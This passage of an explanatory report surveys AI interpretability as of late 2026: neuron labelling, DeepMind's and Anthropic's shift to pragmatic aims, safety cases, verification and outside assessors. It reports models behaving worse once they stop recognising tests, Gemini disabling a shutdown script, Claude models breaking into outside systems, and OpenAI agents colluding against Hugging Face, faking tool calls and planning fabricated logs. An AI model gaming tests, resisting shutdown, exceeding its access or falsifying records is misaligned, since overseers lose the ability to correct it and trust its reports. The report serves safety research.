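Whether that is a lot depends on where the unexplained poles are. Suppose 3% of poles are unexplained and they are scattered at random. A computation that uses 20 poles then has a 46% chance of including at least one unexplained pole ($1 - 0.97^{20}$), and a computation that uses 100 has a 95% chance. Gaps like these would do little harm, because an auditor who understood 97 of 100 parts would probably recognise what the computation was for.

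Unlabeled poles are less worrying if they are scattered, but poles that are rarely active are presumably among the hardest to label, since there are few examples to look at. A backdoor with a rare trigger could depend on such a pole. Small numbers of neurons can also have large effects. The *Neuron Persona Library* describes pushing each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

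Wrong labels could be a bigger problem than missing ones. If one in twenty of the "one main job" labels were wrong, about 147,000 poles would be mislabeled, more than the number left unexplained, and an auditor wouldn't know which ones.

### "A major moment in scientific history", or fine

Ball wrote that day that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". He hoped alignment could now become a "normal science", and expected that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written very pessimistically about AI risk, would have to lower his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

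Ball is more careful in his newsletter than in his post. He says that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about neurons and wrong about what follows, and that interpretability is still very far from solved. Most of what he writes about alignment is conditional on interpretability being solved. If it were, he says, developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, find out exactly why it did something strange, and run a near-perfect "brain scan" on it whenever it was in use.

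Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that half his feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field treating the post as the second coming, and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, saying it was fine. Gao was the lead author of the OpenAI work that trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4. Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

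*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a researcher can know what most of a model's neurons respond to and still explain very little of what the model does.

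IBTimes UK considers Yudkowsky the sharpest sceptic because he answered with a pointed parable, while Mowshowitz thinks he has become very slightly less pessimistic.

Mowshowitz thinks the work is good and has "the ring of truth", and he now expects some tasks to be easier than he did before. He doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment. That seems about right on the evidence so far. The Inception example is persuasive because anyone can check it, while the figures for language models still depend on Goodfire's own judgement of how good its labels are. After the 30 October revision, Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, still warned that the findings were unverified and had not been peer reviewed.

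### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

A month after the essay, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* revealed that OpenAI and Goodfire had been talking. The fullest account of the report is *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI approached Goodfire several times over the summer, while investigating safety incidents involving its own models. A senior executive suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion, or finding some other commercial arrangement. No purchase followed, because Goodfire's managers thought they could make more by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. The two companies agreed on a partnership instead, which they announced in November. According to The Information's *The Controversial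 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Two of the most excited reactions therefore came from employees of a company that had been trying to buy or work with the author's employer. Nothing reported so far suggests that Ball or roon took part in the talks or knew about them, and roon says he heard about the results directly from Cammarata. Their enthusiasm could well be sincere. But the praise and the $5 billion may both reflect one company's opinion, so they aren't necessarily independent signs that the work is important. Readers in October couldn't have taken the talks into account.

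The critics have interests too. Nanda runs a rival company's interpretability team, and Gao spent years on a method that Cammarata thinks may be unnecessary. Anthropic, another rival of OpenAI's, put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025. In Wybitul's feed, people who do this research were less enthusiastic than people who don't, and that is a better reason to give their view some weight than where anyone works.

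### From labelled neurons to assured behaviour

Cammarata's argument has four steps. First, networks learn only by generalising, so researchers can study them with ordinary science. Second, with modern models and tools, that science goes better than most people expect. Third, understanding compounds, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each piece that fits constrains the pieces around it. The fourth step, which he labels "highly speculative", is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term.

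He has put the claim more strongly elsewhere. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, which relays a Business Insider story, reports that he wrote that almost the whole network is interpretable if people look closely enough. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and he has acknowledged that some readers took it too far and that it isn't a full solution. He doesn't claim that anyone can now certify a model as safe, and even if his figures are right, doing so would take a good deal more work.

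A neuron's label may not show what the neuron does in combination with others. Nanda's example is that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B's poles form about 5.4 trillion pairs, and a plan would presumably use far more than two poles. Most pairs do nothing interesting, so an auditor doesn't have to check them all, but the labels of the individual poles don't show which pairs matter. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question. His jigsaw argument, that a wrong label should clash with the labels around it, is a partial answer, but a wrong label could also mislead whoever labels its neighbours.

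Neurons are also only part of the model. Each layer's neurons add their results to a shared list of numbers that later layers read. In Qwen3-32B, this list has 5,120 entries for each piece of text, and more than 1.6 million neurons write to it, about 320 per entry, so the directions they write in can't all be at right angles. Superposition could therefore persist in the signals between neurons even if every neuron had only one function. Labelling neurons doesn't explain attention either. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview that predates the essay, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that neurons were already fairly tractable and that he expected researchers to need different tools for the shared signals and for attention.

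Cammarata's own view complicates Ball's hope of turning down deception. He considers "deception" a useful first frame, but expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking. Instead of one deception neuron to switch off, there might be neurons for a reader's expectations, for leaving things out and for sounding confident, all of which an honest model also needs. Cammarata has come to think of neurons less as nouns and more as gates that control what passes through a region of the network. If he's right, an auditor would have to know what each gate lets through in a given situation, which is harder than labelling the neuron.

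The labels would also have to stay accurate through training. A developer who updates a model has to check whether its neurons still have the same functions. Penalising particular neurons during training may cause the model to move the same computation to others, as with probes.

The hidden-objective game from Anthropic's audits would be a good test of how much neuron labels help an auditor. Someone could label the neurons of the model used in the game, give the labels to agents that can't see the training data, and check whether they win more often than agents did with natural language autoencoders. To find the objective, the agents would have to combine many labels into an account of what the model pursues and why, which is much closer to what Ball hopes for than a count of neurons with clear labels.

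## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic revised their aims

When Cammarata published his essay in October 2026, two leading interpretability teams were already moving away from trying to understand whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025. Anthropic's team, whose results Amodei had cited to support his forecasts, announced a similar change a year later. Both teams still study models' internals, but they now look for problems where a partial understanding might be enough.

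### What Nanda stopped expecting

Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, explained his change of mind in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He had entered the field thinking that researchers might work out what every neuron does and how the neurons fit together. An early project encouraged him. He studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) and found the elegant algorithm it used. He knew the larger ambition might fail, but thought the chance of getting very far was high enough to make it worth pursuing.

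Nanda told Wiblin, the interviewer, that the ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". As in his May post, he doubts that interpretability or any other method can rule out deception, and he compares such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you. Wiblin was blunter in his summary of the episode, where he called the most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda summarized his own change of view as going from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of "a medium big deal".

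Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people "muddle through" if other methods fill the gaps. The numbers are illustrative, but taken literally they mean the tools would miss about 19% of what the model is thinking (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and wouldn't show whether the missing part was important.

Nanda still expects interpretability to help with the uses he had listed in May, such as suppressing evaluation awareness during tests, monitoring models with probes and investigating strange behaviour. He said monitoring has to be cheap, because a monitor that cost as much to run as Gemini would double Google's bill. He also cautioned that people have had years to practise jailbreaking models but hardly any opportunity to attack the probes that catch harmful requests.

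Nanda also gave an example of a celebrated result that later work weakened. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced a fact, but if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome". The edit had probably left the old fact in place and added a new one strong enough to override it. Nanda thinks many attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge also leave that knowledge in place.

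### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made Nanda's view his team's policy. The team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to explain nearly everything a network computes, as its main goal. It said that its own and others' progress had been disappointing, and listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors. When researchers disable one component, others can take over its function. Models also now write long chains of reasoning and use software while doing so, which spreads a decision over far more computation than the choice of a single word.

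The team can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and money, and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. But it regards reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

The team instead starts from a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The researchers can't study future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. Anthropic's hidden-objective game is one of their examples. For more open-ended research, they aim to follow their curiosity for two weeks and then look for a task to test whether they have learned anything.

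One project the team supervised shows how such a test can work. The researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, which is better evidence for the explanation than a convincing diagram would be.

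The team's leading example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a "test" direction computed from a pair of contrasting prompts, much as Anthropic later did with Opus 4.6. When the team ran the tests again, the rate was roughly 8%.

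In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. A simple subtraction had worked, and sparse autoencoders had done no better.

Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than the measured 8%, because steering only partly removed its awareness of being tested, or lower, because steering can have side effects that raise the measured rate. Google DeepMind reports that several other steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail. An auditor therefore has to choose a vector, and choosing the one that produces the most misbehaviour would decide the result in advance. DeepMind advises choosing by how well the vector suppresses test awareness, without considering the misbehaviour rate. This is sound, but if several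 vectors are equally good at stopping the model from mentioning tests, an auditor can't tell from its output which of them removed the belief that it was being tested. Anthropic later removed about 30 word directions from Sonnet's workspace, which also led to some blackmail, so the effect at least doesn't depend on one particular vector.

DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. In one of the team's own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would get it shut down. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that the shutdown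 came first, it always complied, and they ended the project.

The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. This is a considerable change for interpretability researchers, who look inside models largely because they consider internals more trustworthy than a model's words. The team reached this conclusion about models that wrote down most of their reasoning.

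Proxy tasks can mislead too. DeepMind points out that a lie detector that fires only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on many benchmarks but miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, calls the case for the new approach "quietly broken" and says the approach keeps interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream measure. Scores on that measure could improve without anybody understanding the model better. DeepMind would probably accept that for a tool such as steering, and its answer to the general danger is to keep asking how the proxy might diverge from the real goal.

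### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted "substantially" over the previous year. The team had focused mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction, instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

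His first reason is that safety work at Anthropic already needs interpretability. Researchers want to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape later models.

Another reason is concern that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that if more of the thinking happens without words, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations. Anthropic's management shares the concern. Three days before the update, Amodei published an essay about delaying the training of the company's next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is assessing the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and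 monitorability before using them in training.

Lindsey's team has also put a lot of work into investigating real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and was in transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

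Those searches found the break-ins with black-box methods, by looking for signs such as web addresses in text. Explaining the break-ins is harder. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a company it believes is fictional is much less alarming than one that has noticed the company is real. The model's text may not show which of these happened, and Lindsey wants interpretability to answer this kind of question.

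The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how training on one kind of example changes what a model does in other situations.

Some older lines of work also continue around the team. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, includes a new variety of sparse autoencoder from the company's fellowship programme. In November two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which applies an idea close to Cammarata's to safety tasks. The idea is that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search,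 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. The theory of neurons is basic science, but Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons with simpler tools, much as DeepMind recommends.

### The dates so far

Neither of the dates in Amodei's 2025 essay has passed. The table lists them alongside the periods in which the two teams now want their work to produce results.

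| Source | Aim | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Reliably detect most model problems | 2027 |
| Amodei, April 2025 | An "MRI" for even very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Useful progress on problems that matter for AGI | Within about 10 years, with particular value on the next 2 to 5 |
| Lindsey, December 2026 | Effects on safety work | Immediately, or by about June 2028 |

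The first two rows are a goal and a bet about what interpretability will achieve. The last two are rules for choosing projects, so a team could follow them and still miss the 2027 goal.

If the goal means by the end of 2027, Anthropic had almost 13 months left when Lindsey published his update. His 6 to 18 months run from June 2027 to June 2028, so monitoring and root-cause work that produces results on schedule could count towards the goal. Agents with natural language autoencoders had a 12–15% success rate in the hidden-objective game, while reliably detecting "most" problems would presumably require well over half, on many kinds of flaw. Repeated runs would raise the figure, and the field can advance a lot in a year, but meeting the goal would take a large improvement.

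Amodei's 5-to-10-year bet is harder to assess from either team's plans. The earliest date it covers is April 2030, almost two years after Lindsey's horizon ends. DeepMind doubts that near-complete understanding is achievable soon, but a scan could find many faults without it. Amodei also wrote of an MRI accurate enough to reveal a model's inner workings fully, and the teams' positions do count against that. DeepMind thinks such understanding is still far out of reach, and Anthropic's team no longer makes it the main focus.

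### Concession or progress

The critics can claim much of this as a concession. DeepMind's obstacles overlap heavily with those Nanda listed in May 2025 and with the complaints of Hendrycks and Hiscott. The method that rescued the Sonnet 4.5 tests is close to the top-down approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar history of the wider field, in which researchers gave up looking for "One True Technique" after maps of features failed to outperform simpler methods at practical tasks.

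Across the field, more researchers still worked on reverse engineering, the older programme, than on pragmatic interpretability in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, and its page on *Reverse engineering* put the older programme at 100 to 200. Those estimates predate most of the shift at Anthropic.

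Hendrycks and Hiscott had also said that returns on interpretability were "roughly nonexistent", and the teams have conceded nothing like that. Anthropic could not have interpreted its 0% result without the steering experiment. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their explanations to trace the model's unprompted Russian to faulty training data. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, as Nanda had suspected. This matters to any company that plans to publish a model's weights and relies on unlearning to remove its knowledge of how to write cyberattacks.

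Lindsey's reasons for the shift are weaker evidence of success, because most of them explain why interpretability tools are needed rather than how accurate they are. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, that also weakens part of the case for DeepMind's approach. The shutdown study was quick because Gemini wrote down its confusion. If a model did the same thing without writing out its reasoning, investigators would have to rely on experiments with its prompts and on tools that both teams describe as incomplete.

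The teams have given up on full understanding as the main route to safety, at least for now, and have better evidence than they had in 2024 that partial understanding is useful. Whether this helps with the 2027 goal depends on whether it can find problems that nobody has noticed. In the successes above, researchers usually had a clue to start from, such as a suspiciously perfect score or an answer in the wrong language. DeepMind still rates sparse autoencoders highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, and Lindsey's plan to monitor unspoken misalignment could catch problems that leave no trace in the text. The most convincing evidence for the plan would be a case in which monitoring activations first revealed a problem that investigators then confirmed by other means.

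## Safety cases, outside assessors and verification

A developer that finds no hidden problems in a model and wants to release it has to convince other people that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic sketched how interpretability might help with this, and researchers have since proposed ways to certify interpretations and present them to regulators. But when outside investigators looked into the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, they relied on what the models had written.

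### From a clean reading to a safety case

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic drafted arguments it might need for future models. In the company's safety policy, ASL-4 was a level for models more dangerous than those it then had. One of the sketches relies on mechanistic interpretability to address the risk that a misaligned model commits sabotage. This sketch is hypothetical and makes no claim about any existing model.

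Any argument of this kind has to conclude that the model isn't sabotaging anything from the fact that the developer's tools found no sign of sabotage. That inference needs at least five premises, and as of late 2026 some are better supported than others.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage depends on internal states that tools could read | Good for staged lies, most of which Apollo's probes caught. Weak for habits that involve no thought of deceiving anyone |
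| The developer's tools would detect those states | Success rates only for staged lies and planted flaws, such as 12–15% in Anthropic's hidden-objective game |
| The developer looked at the situations in which the model would act | Some for ordinary use, which developers can sample. Little for rare triggers |
| Neither training nor the model has moved the signs out of view | Experiments on small models, where records confirmed that the cheating had stopped |
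| The result still holds for the version in use | Natural language autoencoders partly carried over to altered versions of a model |

Better tools wouldn't fully establish the first premise. If GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without planning to, a tool that looked for deceptive planning could correctly find none, but the developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the model's work was sound.

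The developer also needs all five premises to be true. If it were 90% sure of each, and they were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five are true ($0.9^5$). If one is false, the model might still be safe, but the clean reading would no longer be a good reason to think so.

A safety case requires less of interpretability when it relies mostly on behavioural tests. Researchers then mainly need interpretability tools to show whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, which is roughly how Anthropic has used these tools.

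### What a formal proof would cover

Formal verification, in the strict sense, proves a claim for every input in a given range, often by tracking how far each number in a network can vary.

If a neuron outputs $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ and $x$ can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6, then $2x - 1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the output lies between 0 and 0.2. This proves a bound for infinitely many inputs, and a verifier repeats the calculation layer by layer. But the ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if a later step computes $x - x$, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term can only establish that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Better methods track some of the relationships between terms, but in large language models the ranges often still grow too wide to be useful.

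In September 2026, two researchers at the Technical University of Munich applied such methods to interpretability itself in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). They start from the fact that sparse autoencoders and transcoders are stand-ins for parts of a model, so an auditor who reads their features is reading the stand-in. In their example, an auditor blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen because the active features concern pathogens. When the request is slightly paraphrased, the dominant features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

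To see how common this is, they paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They used small models from five open-weight families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a distilled version of Qwen. Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If $m$ features survive, this is

$$J = \frac{m}{40 - m}$$

Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 features in place for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and 17 for Gemma 2's (average overlaps across layers of 0.37 and 0.78). When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 and 14 remained.

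Some of these changes in features may be accurate, because a paraphrase can also change what the model computes. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, so the model is fragile as well as its interpretation.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also tried to prove how closely the stand-in matches the model. For a sparse autoencoder at one layer, they look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can show that

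$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

The left side is the largest error in any single entry of the activation. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains the activations that the paraphrases produce and everything in between. The true worst-case error is at least as large as any error an attack finds and no larger than the upper limit a verifier finds.

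They report such bounds for all five families, in most detail for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. At one of GPT-2's earliest layers, they certified an error below 1 for the autoencoder, but the paraphrases changed the model's own activations by about as much. The errors grew in later layers, arguably to the point where the interpretations stop being meaningful. Retraining an autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the certified error at a middle layer by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could not guarantee that more than two or three of the top 20 features would survive a paraphrase.

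These are proofs, which earlier work on the accuracy of interpretations in language models could not offer. They are still very far from certifying how a frontier model behaves. Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time because their tools can't yet handle a whole model. They hope to join the layers by proving that everything one block can output falls inside the set already checked for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the sets they can check are about five times too small for this.

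Another obstacle besides scale is that Ladner and Althoff's input sets contain variations on particular sentences, whereas a deployed agent reads web pages, code and messages that nobody has listed in advance. Their proof also only limits a numerical error, and nobody has a formula for "does not sabotage its developer". Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even an accurate stand-in may lack a feature for something unsafe. With a complete certificate of this kind, an auditor would know that the features faithfully describe the model near the inputs checked, but would still have to judge whether what they describe is safe.

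### What regulators could check

People who write about regulation usually use "verify" in a looser sense, to mean that an independent party can get enough access to check a claim and reach the same result. Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that even this is often impossible in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper published in May 2026. They say laws and guidelines increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control. Behavioural tests can't provide that evidence, they argue, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none.

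They call the shortfall the audit gap. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, they estimate how much access its claims presuppose and compare this with the access outside evaluators routinely get. The scale runs from seeing only outputs to examining the weights and beyond. Among their seven main cases, California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does worst. Singapore's AI Verify does best, because many of its requirements are specific enough to test from outside.

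Seth and Sankarapu partly inferred the "demands" in the title. They acknowledge that a company can often satisfy the letter of a law with documents and its own assurances, but they rate whether an outsider could check the underlying claim. They read the primary text of only four of the 21 frameworks.

Their remedy is to add internal evidence to the voluntary testing that companies already allow before release. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons, and support it in three ways:

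- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for this refusal
- an intervention that identifies the components the refusal depends on
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

An outside verifier would rerun all of this in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result whether or not it matched. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum scores beforehand. For example, the probe would have to rank a real case above a harmless one at least 95% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller interventions are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they consider full interventions on the largest models "aspirational".

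One objection Seth and Sankarapu answer is that aviation manages with tests and safety cases, so AI should too. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Another objection is that control methods, which limit the damage even if a model is misaligned, make internal evidence unnecessary. Seth and Sankarapu regard control methods and internal evidence as complementary, because laws often concern the model itself.

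They take most seriously the objection that a probe score could become another fragile proxy that only looks more scientific. They hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence would guard against this. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should demand less ambitious claims rather than accept weaker evidence for the same ones.

Agreement would help less than it appears to if all the evidence depended on the same examples or on the developer's own account of the behaviour. The pilot also covers only claims that a verifier can settle with a set of test cases. One such claim is that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, since anyone can ask it for help and check the response. Test cases can't settle the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is the sort of claim that motivated the paper. The pilot could usefully show that outsiders can reproduce probe results, but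 it wouldn't close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

Some of their evidence for interpretability is weaker than they suggest. They cite Anthropic's hidden-objective game, in which teams with interpretability tools and access to the data did better than a team with neither. Later experiments indicate that the data mattered more than the tools. Their other main example is Apollo's probes, which Apollo tested on staged deception.

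The US government has asked for much less than Seth and Sankarapu want. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and presented this largely as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but did not propose making developers supply interpretability evidence before a release.

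### The evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face together. Three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why.

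In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe evidence that was mainly text. OpenAI gave them the more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents had written before acting. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their main data sources did not include recordings of activations, and they couldn't run new experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

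In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. He concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals during the incident or afterwards. Henry works on probes, so he has a stake in the argument, but anyone can repeat the search.

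Text was enough to answer several important questions. The agents' written reasoning discussed cheating openly, including plans to fabricate a log for the software they thought would grade them. From this and the message board, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI also claims that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running on these agents at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

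But the agents had also tampered with the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found fakes that were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more skilful ones. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the grader to read it, and investigators can't rely on future agents behaving the same way.

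Activations would have given them a second source that this kind of tampering doesn't directly alter. Reading all the activations in detail would have been impractical, though, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than natural language autoencoders can practically cover in full. Probes would have used little enough compute to be practical, but Henry concedes he hasn't shown that his own probes work on agents that know about them.

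Wijk and colleagues already had more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, which had run about 5% of the agents in it. The analysis agents missed data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying but weren't confident that they would have caught it. More evidence from inside the model would also have needed analysis, possibly by the same agents.

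Examining the model's internals might have helped most with questions that OpenAI and METR left out of scope, such as how training produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An investigator could, for example, run saved transcripts through the model and compare its activations with those of earlier versions. That requires the developer to keep the model and let outsiders use it.

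### OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026, after the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that also evaluates AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September. OpenAI says assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment.

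Apollo's task most resembles testing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't answer. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

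METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this review is narrower than the one METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards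 for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz was glad the assessments were happening but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

Goodfire is the only assessor whose announced task centres on model internals. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家 reports that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training, and that Goodfire hopes to find problems that conventional monitoring may miss. This work could produce the kind of evidence the Hugging Face investigators lacked.

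The public may see little of Goodfire's assessment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses, which is a looser commitment than Apollo's two reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. Mowshowitz thought the assessment looked a lot like contract work.

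Such contract work may well make OpenAI's models safer. It's less useful as independent evidence that they are safe, because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve the models. This raises the problem Amodei described in his footnote. Goodfire could partly avoid it by withholding some of its probes from the people who train the models, running them only on the finished version and publishing the results.
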